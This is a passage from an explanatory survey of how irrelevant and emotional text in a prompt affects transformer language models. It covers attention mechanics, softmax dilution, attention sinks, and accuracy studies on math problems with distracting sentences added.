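# How irrelevant and emotional text in a prompt affects transformer language models

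## How a transformer language model uses everything in its prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, the model computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and a long answer is the result of many such steps in a row. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. In a transformer any word of the prompt can affect the continuation, including words that have nothing to do with the task. Two prompts from the research literature illustrate this:

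- "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is"
- "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is"

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the first as its running example. The right answer is Berlin, and the added sentence about the usefulness of computers is irrelevant to it. A capable model will usually still answer "Berlin", but the added sentence may make that word somewhat less probable and words about computers somewhat more probable. If the model was already close to an error on a question, a small shift could change its answer.

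The second, from *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025), has no right answer, since her passion could be painting, chess or anything else. The lost keys might darken the tone and make her passion sadder.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, word pieces and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A word's token usually includes the space before it, so the same word can be split differently when the space is missing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. Experimenters have to allow for split words when they score an answer. For a question about the capital of Nigeria, *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scored the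 token "Abu", the first piece of "Abuja".

For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$,

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.7. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

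The difference between logits and probabilities matters for nearly every experiment on irrelevant text. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Berlin", "Munich" and "computers", with logits 3, 1 and 0. "Berlin" then has a probability of 84%. If the logit of "computers" rises to 1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of "Berlin" falls to 79%, although its own logit has not changed. A fall in probability therefore does not show whether the added sentence lowered the correct token's logit or only raised another token's. Kukreja and colleagues track the logit of the correct token separately for this reason.

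### The residual stream and the layers

The computation starts with a table that assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). From there on, each position in the prompt has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to that vector without replacing it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ goes through layer $l$ in two steps:

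$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first step in each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, small units that work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The second step adds the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into logits.

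Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information tends to stay available. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel in which content persists unless a later layer deletes it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on the same property, which lets an attention head recover information that a much earlier layer wrote at another position.

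An MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues liken this to a memory lookup. The first matrix holds patterns, and when the vector matches one, the second matrix supplies content to add. An MLP can add material associated with Germany at the position of "Germany", and material associated with computers at "Computers". It processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. "Computers" can therefore affect the prediction after "is" only through attention heads, perhaps by way of positions in between.

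A mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. An irrelevant sentence placed before a question can therefore change the vector of every word in the question, but the same sentence placed after the question can affect only later positions.

### What an attention head computes

An attention head has two parts. The query-key part determines how much weight the head gives to each position, and the output-value part determines what the head outputs given those weights.

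For the first part, the head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score for how well the two match. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

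Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a range where its gradients are too small to train on effectively. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

For the second part, the head passes the vector at each position through two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

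$$\text{head}_h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that which position a head reads from is separable from what effect that position then has on the output, so attention weights alone do not measure influence. A head may put most of its weight on a comma and write almost nothing from it, or put a tenth of its weight on a word and write a long vector.

The following example uses invented numbers to show all the steps in order. The prompt has three tokens, "Computers", "Germany" and "is", and the example follows one head with $d_h = 4$. The last token, "is", has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). To keep the output readable, the example tracks only two directions of the residual stream, one that raises the logit of "Berlin" and one that raises the logit of "software".

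| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Vector to write (Berlin, software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| Germany | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| is | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |

The weights come from the exponentials of 1, 2 and 0, which are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, each divided by their sum of 11.11. The head then writes

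$$0.245\,(0,2) + 0.665\,(3,0) + 0.090\,(0,0) \approx (2.00,\ 0.49)$$

into the residual stream at "is". Now delete "Computers" and repeat the sum. The weights on "Germany" and "is" become 0.88 and 0.12, and the head writes (2.64, 0).

The extra word added a push towards "software" and cut the push towards "Berlin" from 2.64 to 2.00. The vector from "Computers" contains nothing that opposes "Berlin". The push fell only because the weights must sum to 1, so any weight on "Computers" is taken from other tokens. The size of the loss depends on the dot product for "Computers". If it had been −10, the word's weight would have been below 0.001 and the loss negligible. In a real model, some of the hundreds of other heads may make up the difference, and an added sentence also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers, which the toy example holds fixed.

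### Five classes of context

Kukreja and colleagues sort text placed before a query into five classes by how it relates to the query, using "The capital of Germany is" as their example.

| Class | Example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the correct answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Asserts a wrong answer to the same question |
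| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Gives the same kind of fact about something else |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | Makes a coherent statement from an unrelated domain |
| Random | "Calculator." | Consists of an arbitrary token or short string |

The random class serves as a control. If the single word "Calculator" did as much harm as a full sentence about computers, the sentence's content would be unlikely to be the cause. The effects differ by class in both size and direction. In the reported measurements, the golden and related sentences raise the logit of "Berlin", and the other three classes lower it.

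Kukreja and colleagues call this partition standard, but the labels vary between studies. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) studied systems that fetch documents for a model to read. They use "random" for a whole document drawn from the collection and "distracting" for a document that resembles the question but lacks the answer. Niu and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a false statement about something the question does not ask about, such as "On the inside, bananas are green" in front of a question about mangoes. That statement does not suggest an answer to the question, whereas "The capital of Germany is Munich" contradicts the right answer to a question about Germany's capital. A result about one kind of counterfactual context need not hold for the other.

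### Why "irrelevant" is hard to define

The usual test of relevance is whether the text contains the information needed to answer. Niu and colleagues show that very different kinds of text fail this test. If the question is which continent Greece is on, they include "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", the false statement "Greece is in Asia", and the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". One would not expect all four to affect a model in the same way.

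Text that doesn't contain the answer can even help. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football", which are reasonable but not what the experimenters intended. When they put "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, the top candidates became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first piece of "Castilian". The added sentence offers no evidence about Argentina, but it makes clear what sort of answer is expected.

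Irrelevant context is text that gives no evidence about the answer to the question. Text can be irrelevant in this sense and still be useful. The five-way scheme handles this difficulty by putting sentences like the Russian one in a separate class, "related", and keeping "irrelevant" for text that shares no entity, relation or topic with the question. This is clearer, but people still have to judge what counts as a shared topic.

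Irrelevant text can contain an off-topic fact, an unrelated concept or an affective cue. Researchers can add off-topic facts, such as "Computers are useful", to questions and check whether accuracy drops. Other experiments insert an unrelated concept into an open-ended prompt and look for its associations in the output. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* An affective cue is wording that carries an emotion or mood without changing the task, like the lost keys. Köprü and colleagues call the carry-over of that mood into the output expression leakage, and distinguish it from semantic leakage because it changes how the model writes rather than what it writes.

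Leaked concepts and leaked mood are hard to separate in practice, because a sentence about lost keys also mentions keys. If the model continued with "Her passion is collecting antique locks", the concept would have leaked but not the mood. To separate the effect of sentiment from that of adding any sentence, Köprü and colleagues pair each prompt with a positive, a neutral and a negative addition of similar length. For "Her passion is", the positive addition describes a compliment from a stranger and the neutral one describes a walk down the hallway. These sentences still differ in subject as well as mood, so the comparison has to rest on many prompts.

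### Base and instruction-tuned models

Most experiments that look inside a model use a base model, whereas chat assistants use instruction-tuned models. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains the difference. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token across a huge body of web pages, books, papers and code. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train a base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, with special markers to show where each begins. Only the tokens of the response count towards the training signal. Developers often then train the model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one.

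Chan and colleagues argue that an error by a base model means something different from an error by an instruction-tuned model. A base model's training rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. A textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake, and a base model that answers a quiz question wrongly may be reproducing that pattern. They conclude that findings about the reasoning of base models cannot simply carry over to instruction-tuned ones. This warning applies to the head-level evidence about irrelevant text, because Kukreja and colleagues tested only base models, and Niu and colleagues tested four base models and one instruction-tuned model.

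The evidence suggests that instruction tuning preserves much of a model's inner workings. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads behind a model's tendency to agree with an opinion stated in the prompt, before and after tuning. The two versions shared seven of the ten most important heads in the early group and nine of ten in the late group. However, the ten strongest early heads, which carry the stated opinion, had on average more than twice the effect in the tuned model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) found a larger change in a simpler behaviour, the processing of repeated words, which instruction tuning shifted from what the study calls automatic to controlled. A head found to matter in a base model is therefore a fair candidate for a role in the tuned version, but its strength there has to be measured again. The overlap in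 heads is also only indirect evidence about irrelevant text, because a user's opinion about the answer is very different from an irrelevant remark about computers.

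## Theory: why attention gives irrelevant words some weight

Irrelevant text can affect the output for two reasons. First, the softmax function gives some weight to every token that a head can attend to. Second, models learn in training to use text that has no bearing on the question, because it often still helps predict the next word. Theorems and measurements support the softmax explanation. The evidence for the training explanation is weaker, but it explains more about the direction in which irrelevant text shifts the output.

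### Softmax and dilution

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero. An attention head can therefore give an irrelevant word a very small weight, but not exactly zero. (The exceptions are later positions, whose scores the mask sets to minus infinity, and extremely small weights, which computers round down to zero.) One tiny weight has little effect, but the weights on many irrelevant words in a long prompt can add up.

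Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than each of $n$ irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the relevant token's weight is 0.94 for $n = 10$, 0.60 for $n = 100$ and 0.13 for $n = 1000$. Its lead stays the same, and its weight falls only because there are more irrelevant tokens, an effect called attention dilution. Keeping the weight at 0.9 would require a lead of $\ln(9n)$, which grows by 2.3 with every tenfold increase in $n$, from 4.5 for ten irrelevant tokens to 9.1 for a thousand.

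Dilution depends on the other tokens' scores as well as how many there are. If another token scores as high as the relevant one, it gets as much weight as 148 of the irrelevant tokens.

### The leaky attention bound

In the example the lead of 5 was an assumption, and a head with a larger lead would hold out for longer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, prove that dilution wins eventually if scores stay within a fixed range. Their proposition, "leaky soft attention", assumes that every vector entering the head has a length of at most 1. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which the combined query-key matrix can stretch a vector. Every score then lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. (They leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which only rescales $\sigma$.) In the best case the relevant token scores $\sigma$ and all the others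 score $-\sigma$, so in a prompt of $T$ tokens no weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{\sigma}}{e^{\sigma} + (T-1)e^{-\sigma}} = 1 - \frac{T-1}{T-1+e^{2\sigma}}$$

Once $T$ is comparable to $e^{2\sigma}$, a fixed fraction of the attention must go to other tokens. The example above is the case $\sigma = 2.5$, so such a head could not have done better.

The assumption is reasonable because transformers normally rescale vectors to a standard size before attention, and the weight matrices do not change after training. But the bound is loose for heads with large scores. With $\sigma = 5$, a head could keep a weight of 0.9 on one token among about 2,400 others, and with $\sigma = 10$, it could do so among more than 50 million. The proposition therefore shows that leakage must occur once a prompt is long enough, but not that it matters at the lengths people use.

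Attention weight on irrelevant tokens also need not change the result. Liu and colleagues point out that a head's output-value matrices can map those tokens to zero. The head's output is then shorter but still points in the right direction, and a later rescaling step can restore its length. Dilution does harm only if the irrelevant tokens also add something to the output.

Liu and colleagues used an artificial language to test how reliably transformers ignore text. Each sequence is a series of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must output the bit that followed the most recent "write". A small transformer can in principle do this perfectly. They trained a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters on sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". It made sporadic errors both on test sequences with 98% and on those with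 10%. A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory and has no attention, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Dilution would predict the errors at 98%. The errors at 10% need another explanation, since there is less to ignore. Those sequences contain more writes, and earlier writes look just like the one the model needs. Penalties that encouraged sharper attention cut the errors by about a factor of ten but never eliminated them, and some sharpened heads put most of their attention on the wrong write.

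### Attention sinks

Softmax also causes a problem when nothing in the prompt is relevant to a head, because the head's attention weights must still sum to 1. Many heads respond only to specific patterns. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B, first reported by Barbero and colleagues, that responds to apostrophes. At other positions, spreading its weight over the prompt would add an average of unrelated words to the residual stream. The head instead puts its weight on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text and has no content of its own.

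A token that absorbs weight in this way is called an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens get high attention but contribute small vectors, so the head does almost nothing. *FocuSFT* (2026) suggests that the first tokens become sinks because they are the only ones that every later position can see. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

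When a head has nothing relevant to attend to, a sink gives it some protection against irrelevant text. If the sink scores 5 above each of ten words, the words together get 6% of the attention weight. With a thousand words they get 87%, because a long prompt dilutes a sink just as it dilutes a relevant token. Sinks may also waste attention. *FocuSFT* reports that after standard fine-tuning only 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context, and that its own training method raised this to 41.4%. How much a model gains from this increase depends on whether that content was useful to the heads.

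Ran-Milo proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve one kind of task. The input has a beginning marker, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position a head puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens. The output there has to be zero, so the head's value matrix must map those tokens to nearly zero. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where computing the average requires their content. The weight must therefore go to the marker, which is never part of the average. In a one-layer model, the weight on the marker approaches 1 at every non-trigger position as the worst-case error approaches zero. For deeper models, the theorem only guarantees a sink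 at some position in at least one layer.

ReLU attention, by contrast, sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, without forcing the weights to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker, since a head with nothing to compute can give every token a weight of zero. Consistent with the theory, small trained softmax models developed sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, while small ReLU models reached comparable accuracy without them.

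The proof concerns a synthetic task, and real language may not require an exact zero so strictly. The training objective also seems to matter. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about a million parameters and found that changing only the objective removed almost all of the sink from the same softmax architecture. The two results are compatible because the proof shows that softmax needs a sink when the task calls for doing nothing, and not every task does.

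### Dilution in very long prompts

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a question and a collection of documents and output the four-digit code of the document that answers it. Each training batch contained 256 documents, but they tested the model on up to 10,000 (about a million tokens), using search questions from the MS MARCO dataset. At layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit, they split the combined output of the attention heads into the part that came from the right document and the part from all the others.

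| Documents | Right document's share of the attention output | Size of the attention output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.2% |

The right document's share almost vanished, but the size of the output fell by only about a third, and almost all of what remained came from the wrong documents. The heads were therefore not an example of the harmless case that Liu and colleagues described, in which a head maps irrelevant tokens to nothing.

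Dilution also explained only part of the problem. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer gave its highest score to the right document for 33% of questions, a larger share than the model answered correctly. At 10,000 documents this fell to 8%, so for most questions every head scored a wrong document highest. Gollapudi and colleagues had chosen many of the wrong documents because they resembled a question, and most of those would count as related context in the five-way scheme.

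*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026; a different Liu from the author of the flip-flop study) tests whether accuracy falls because a prompt is long or because it contains text that resembles the target. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler, such as random words, or statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens, but with competing statements of the same total length, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, which are counterfactual context rather than irrelevant text.

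Liu also measured the attention on the correct statement. Across five models, the logarithm of that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, and the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the statement fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Under the formula above, a weight of 0.35 against 32,000 neutral tokens requires a lead of nearly 10, so trained heads can probably reach leads well above 5.

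These results support the softmax account of failures caused by rivals, but give less support to the idea that irrelevant text does harm by sheer quantity. In prompts with no rival code, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. The study is also correlational, and its retrieval tests cover models of at most 3 billion parameters. It uses one simple task, looking up a code, and reasoning may be more fragile.

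### Changing the attention formula

If softmax is the cause, a different formula should help. Fu, Song and colleagues proposed one of the alternatives, Elastic-Softmax, in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026). It computes ordinary softmax weights and then subtracts a small amount from each:

$$a_{i,j} = \max\left(0,\ \text{softmax}_j(s_{i,j}) + \frac{\tau}{i}\right)$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the score and $i$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The offset $\tau$ starts at −1, and each head learns its own value. At −1, the head subtracts the weight each token would get from an even split, and any token whose weight is below that gets a weight of exactly zero.

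Gollapudi and colleagues tested two other changes. Length-aware softmax, or SSMax, multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is an adjustable constant, so the gaps between scores grow with the collection. The second change adds a sink term, $e^b$, to the denominator of softmax, where $b$ is learned in training. This term acts as an imaginary token that contributes nothing, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1.

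The table compares them on the earlier example with $n = 1000$. It uses $\tau = -1$ for Elastic-Softmax, $s = 0.43$ for SSMax (the starting value in the experiments, applied here to $N = 1000$), and a sink term that scores as high as the relevant token.

| Formula | Weight on the relevant token | Total weight on irrelevant tokens | Relevant share of the real tokens' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.129 | 0.871 | 13% |
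| Elastic-Softmax | 0.128 | 0 | 100% |
| SSMax | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |
| Added sink term | 0.114 | 0.771 | 13% |

The sink term shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so it makes the head's output smaller without changing the tokens' relative weights. Consistent with this, it raised accuracy on 10,000 MS MARCO documents from 0.2% to only 2.5%, whereas SSMax raised it to about 17%. Even with SSMax, the right document received just 1.9% of the attention in layer 19. SSMax also slightly reduced accuracy on small collections. On 500 documents from another dataset, Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.5%. Because SSMax enlarges any lead in score, it would also give more weight to a misleading token that scores highest.

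Gollapudi and colleagues got a slightly better result, 18.8%, without changing softmax, by restricting the later layers to the 256 documents that scored highest at layer 16. Removing most of the competing documents worked about as well as reweighting them, which is further evidence that their contribution to the softmax denominator was a main cause.

Elastic-Softmax set almost 60% of attention weights to zero and cut the first token's share from 5.46% to 0.18%. In the same comparison, the model's prediction loss rose slightly, from 2.62 to 2.64, and its average benchmark score went from 45.48 to 45.70. The method needs two passes over the scores, where fast implementations of ordinary softmax need one. In a larger test, with 340-million-parameter models, the full model averaged 48.01 and a version without Elastic-Softmax averaged 48.39. Fu and colleagues made attention much sparser with little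 harm to performance, but the benchmarks, which mostly test common-sense reasoning, show no clear gain from it.

Another approach is gating, in which a head computes ordinary attention and then multiplies its output by a number that depends on the input and can be close to zero. Rizwan and colleagues report that gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in work by Qiu and colleagues, and that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses it. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in their own million-parameter models. Because a gate acts after attention has mixed information from different tokens, it can suppress the output of a head that found nothing useful, but it cannot remove the irrelevant part of a useful mixture.

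Some of these changes are already in use, for instance in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which has an added sink term. So findings about individual heads in models with ordinary softmax, such as Llama-3.1-8B, may not carry over to newer designs.

### The explanation from training

Softmax explains how an irrelevant word gets some weight, but explaining why the model would use that word requires considering what training rewards.

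The documents that a base model learns to predict mostly keep to one topic and mood. In the earlier prompt about the lost keys, the first sentence gives no evidence about anyone's passion, so it is irrelevant to the question. But a document that contained both sentences would probably be a single story with a consistent tone. The lost keys are evidence about that tone, so the first sentence is still relevant to predicting the text.

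An invented example shows how much training favours carrying a mood forward. Suppose that 70% of documents continue gloomily after a gloomy sentence. Training penalises a model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. A model that ignores the mood and gives each continuation 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, while a model that gives the gloomy one 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. Over billions of sentences, training would favour the second model. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often real documents carry the mood forward, so a well-trained base model should show some carry-over.

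The evidence for this explanation is indirect and comes mainly from the flip-flop experiments, where the bits after "ignore" are random and unrelated to the right answer. Training on that language never rewards carrying those bits forward, yet the transformers still made errors, so such a reward cannot be the only cause of mistakes. Liu and colleagues then kept the architecture the same and added rare sequences, those with very many or very few "ignore" instructions, to the training data. This reduced errors far more than enlarging the model or training it for longer, and they found no errors in 6 of 25 runs.

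A transformer with ordinary softmax can learn to ignore text almost perfectly if its training data requires it. Natural text rarely does, because the preceding sentence is usually informative. This fits the training explanation but does not test it. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary documents and another on documents with unrelated sentences inserted at random, then compare how much topic and mood each carries over. Instruction tuning is a further complication because it rewards good responses, which could reduce this carryover.

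### Predictions for one short sentence

Dilution predicts a clear effect in a long prompt full of competitors, but very little effect from a short addition. For example, "Computers are useful." has four tokens. If a relevant token scores 5 higher than each of ten others, adding four more with the same score as the ten reduces its weight from 0.94 to 0.91, far from the level at which Liu's retrieval model began to fail. A short sentence can take much weight only if one of its words scores nearly as high as the relevant one, as "Computers" did in the earlier toy example. The theory doesn't predict which irrelevant words will score high in a real model.

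Dilution also doesn't predict the direction of the effect. "The capital of France is Paris." has more tokens than "Computers are useful.", so under dilution it should lower the logit of the answer "Berlin" more. Kukreja and colleagues found that related sentences like the first raise the logit of "Berlin" and irrelevant ones lower it. The training explanation fits this result better. In a document, a sentence that contains one capital is likely to be followed by another capital, and a sentence about computers is likely to be followed by more text about computers. By the same reasoning, a gloomy sentence should make the continuation gloomier.

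The training explanation is also incomplete, because it explains why words about computers become more likely but not why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls. A loss of attention to "Germany" would explain that fall more naturally. Each explanation may account for part of the effect, and separating them requires experiments on individual heads. Hiding the irrelevant words from a head doesn't cleanly separate them, because the attention weights must still sum to 1 and every remaining word gains some weight.

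## Experiments on accuracy: questions with irrelevant text added

Changes in attention weights and logits matter to a user only when they change the answer. To measure how often that happens, researchers give a model the same question twice, once alone and once with added text that leaves the right answer unchanged. They measure distraction as the fall in accuracy over many questions. The added text may be one sentence, a long document or an old conversation. Some experiments use the same design to test emotional text.

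Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, give an example that runs, slightly shortened:

- Original: Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. How old is Jessica now?
- Added before the question: Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24 in both versions. The added sentence makes Claire's father only 14 years older than his daughter, which can happen when researchers generate sentences from templates.

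### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC test set from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems. They chose 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and generated 58,052 versions, each with one irrelevant sentence added. They then tested two OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000 versions. One of their methods was chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a worked solution so that it writes out its own steps before answering. With this method, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, while text-davinci-003 solved 80.0% and 68.4%.

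The selection of problems probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy for code-davinci-002, which solved only about 60% of a wider set of GSM8K problems with this method. If it solved some of the chosen 100 by luck, it might fail on any altered version, even one with a harmless change. But selection can't explain why some kinds of irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy more than others. Accuracy was 63.1% with sentences on the problem's own topic and 80.7% with off-topic ones, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. It was also lower when the sentence referred to a character in the problem (68.3%, against 76.6% when it didn't). This fits the softmax account, in which text that resembles the relevant words takes the most attention away from them, though the experiment measured only answers, not attention.

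An irrelevant sentence can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model does not use the number in it. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends in a year. The right answer is $48. When a sentence was added about things her neighbour buys every ten months, the model used the ten months under one prompting method and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it left out the ten months but answered $96, the cost of buying a bar every month instead of every two months.

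The model solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a strict test, because each problem had about 40 versions. If errors fell at random, a model with 72.4% accuracy would have almost no chance of solving all 40 versions of a problem, so the errors clustered in certain problems.

Shi and colleagues tried several remedies. The table gives the results for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting.

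| Remedy | Accuracy on altered problems |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| A worked example that contains an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% |
| An instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% |
| Self-consistency: 20 attempts and a majority vote | 88.1% |

Self-consistency raised accuracy on the original problems by only one point, so it mostly helped with the altered ones. For 99.7% of the altered problems, at least one of the 20 attempts was right, so the irrelevant sentence made a correct solution less likely but rarely ruled one out. Self-consistency requires twenty times as much computation, and even the best method combined with it solved every version of only 45 of the 100 problems.

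### Clauses that suggest a calculation

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a test set whose irrelevant clauses are harder to ignore because they seem to matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

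Such clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%. (A reasoning model has extra training to work through a problem at length before it answers.) Small open models lost far more accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues included eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause. Some models remained about as inaccurate as before, while others improved considerably. Including eight solved problems that contained irrelevant clauses did not change Llama-3-8B's accuracy and slightly lowered Phi-3's.

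Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally. Some of the errors can also be explained by a reasonable assumption that every detail in a question matters. For example, one question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. A person might assume that the donation matters, because school problems rarely include useless details. The problems in the models' training data probably rarely included them either, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. Training on such problems would reward a model for using every number it is given, much as training on ordinary documents rewards it for staying on topic.

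GSM-NoOp had no matched control sentences, so it could not show which feature of the clauses lowered accuracy. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the unreleased test set and added controls. One control was a neutral sentence without numbers, and another was a neutral sentence that mentioned the same number as the misleading clause but implied no calculation. They also tested problems with a relevant extra clause that required one more step. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their steps.

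| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence, no number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Neutral sentence with a number | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Relevant clause that requires one more step | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Irrelevant clause that suggests a calculation | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |

A neutral sentence without numbers had almost no effect, which agrees with the prediction that a short addition causes little dilution. Most of the harm came from text that suggested a calculation. In all three models, a clause that the solver should ignore reduced accuracy at least three times as much as one that made the problem longer.

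These figures are for clauses chosen to distract. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three for each problem template, and a person picked one that was plausible enough to mislead. The three tested models date from 2024, so newer ones may make this mistake less often. Qu and Gomes dispute the conclusion that models only match patterns. They argue that the models form a plan for the solution and that the clause corrupts it. They corrected about half the failures by amplifying certain attention heads.

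### Documents, conversations and agents

Outside maths tests, irrelevant text often arrives as a search result or an earlier conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such material to eleven existing tests of question answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appeared in four conditions:

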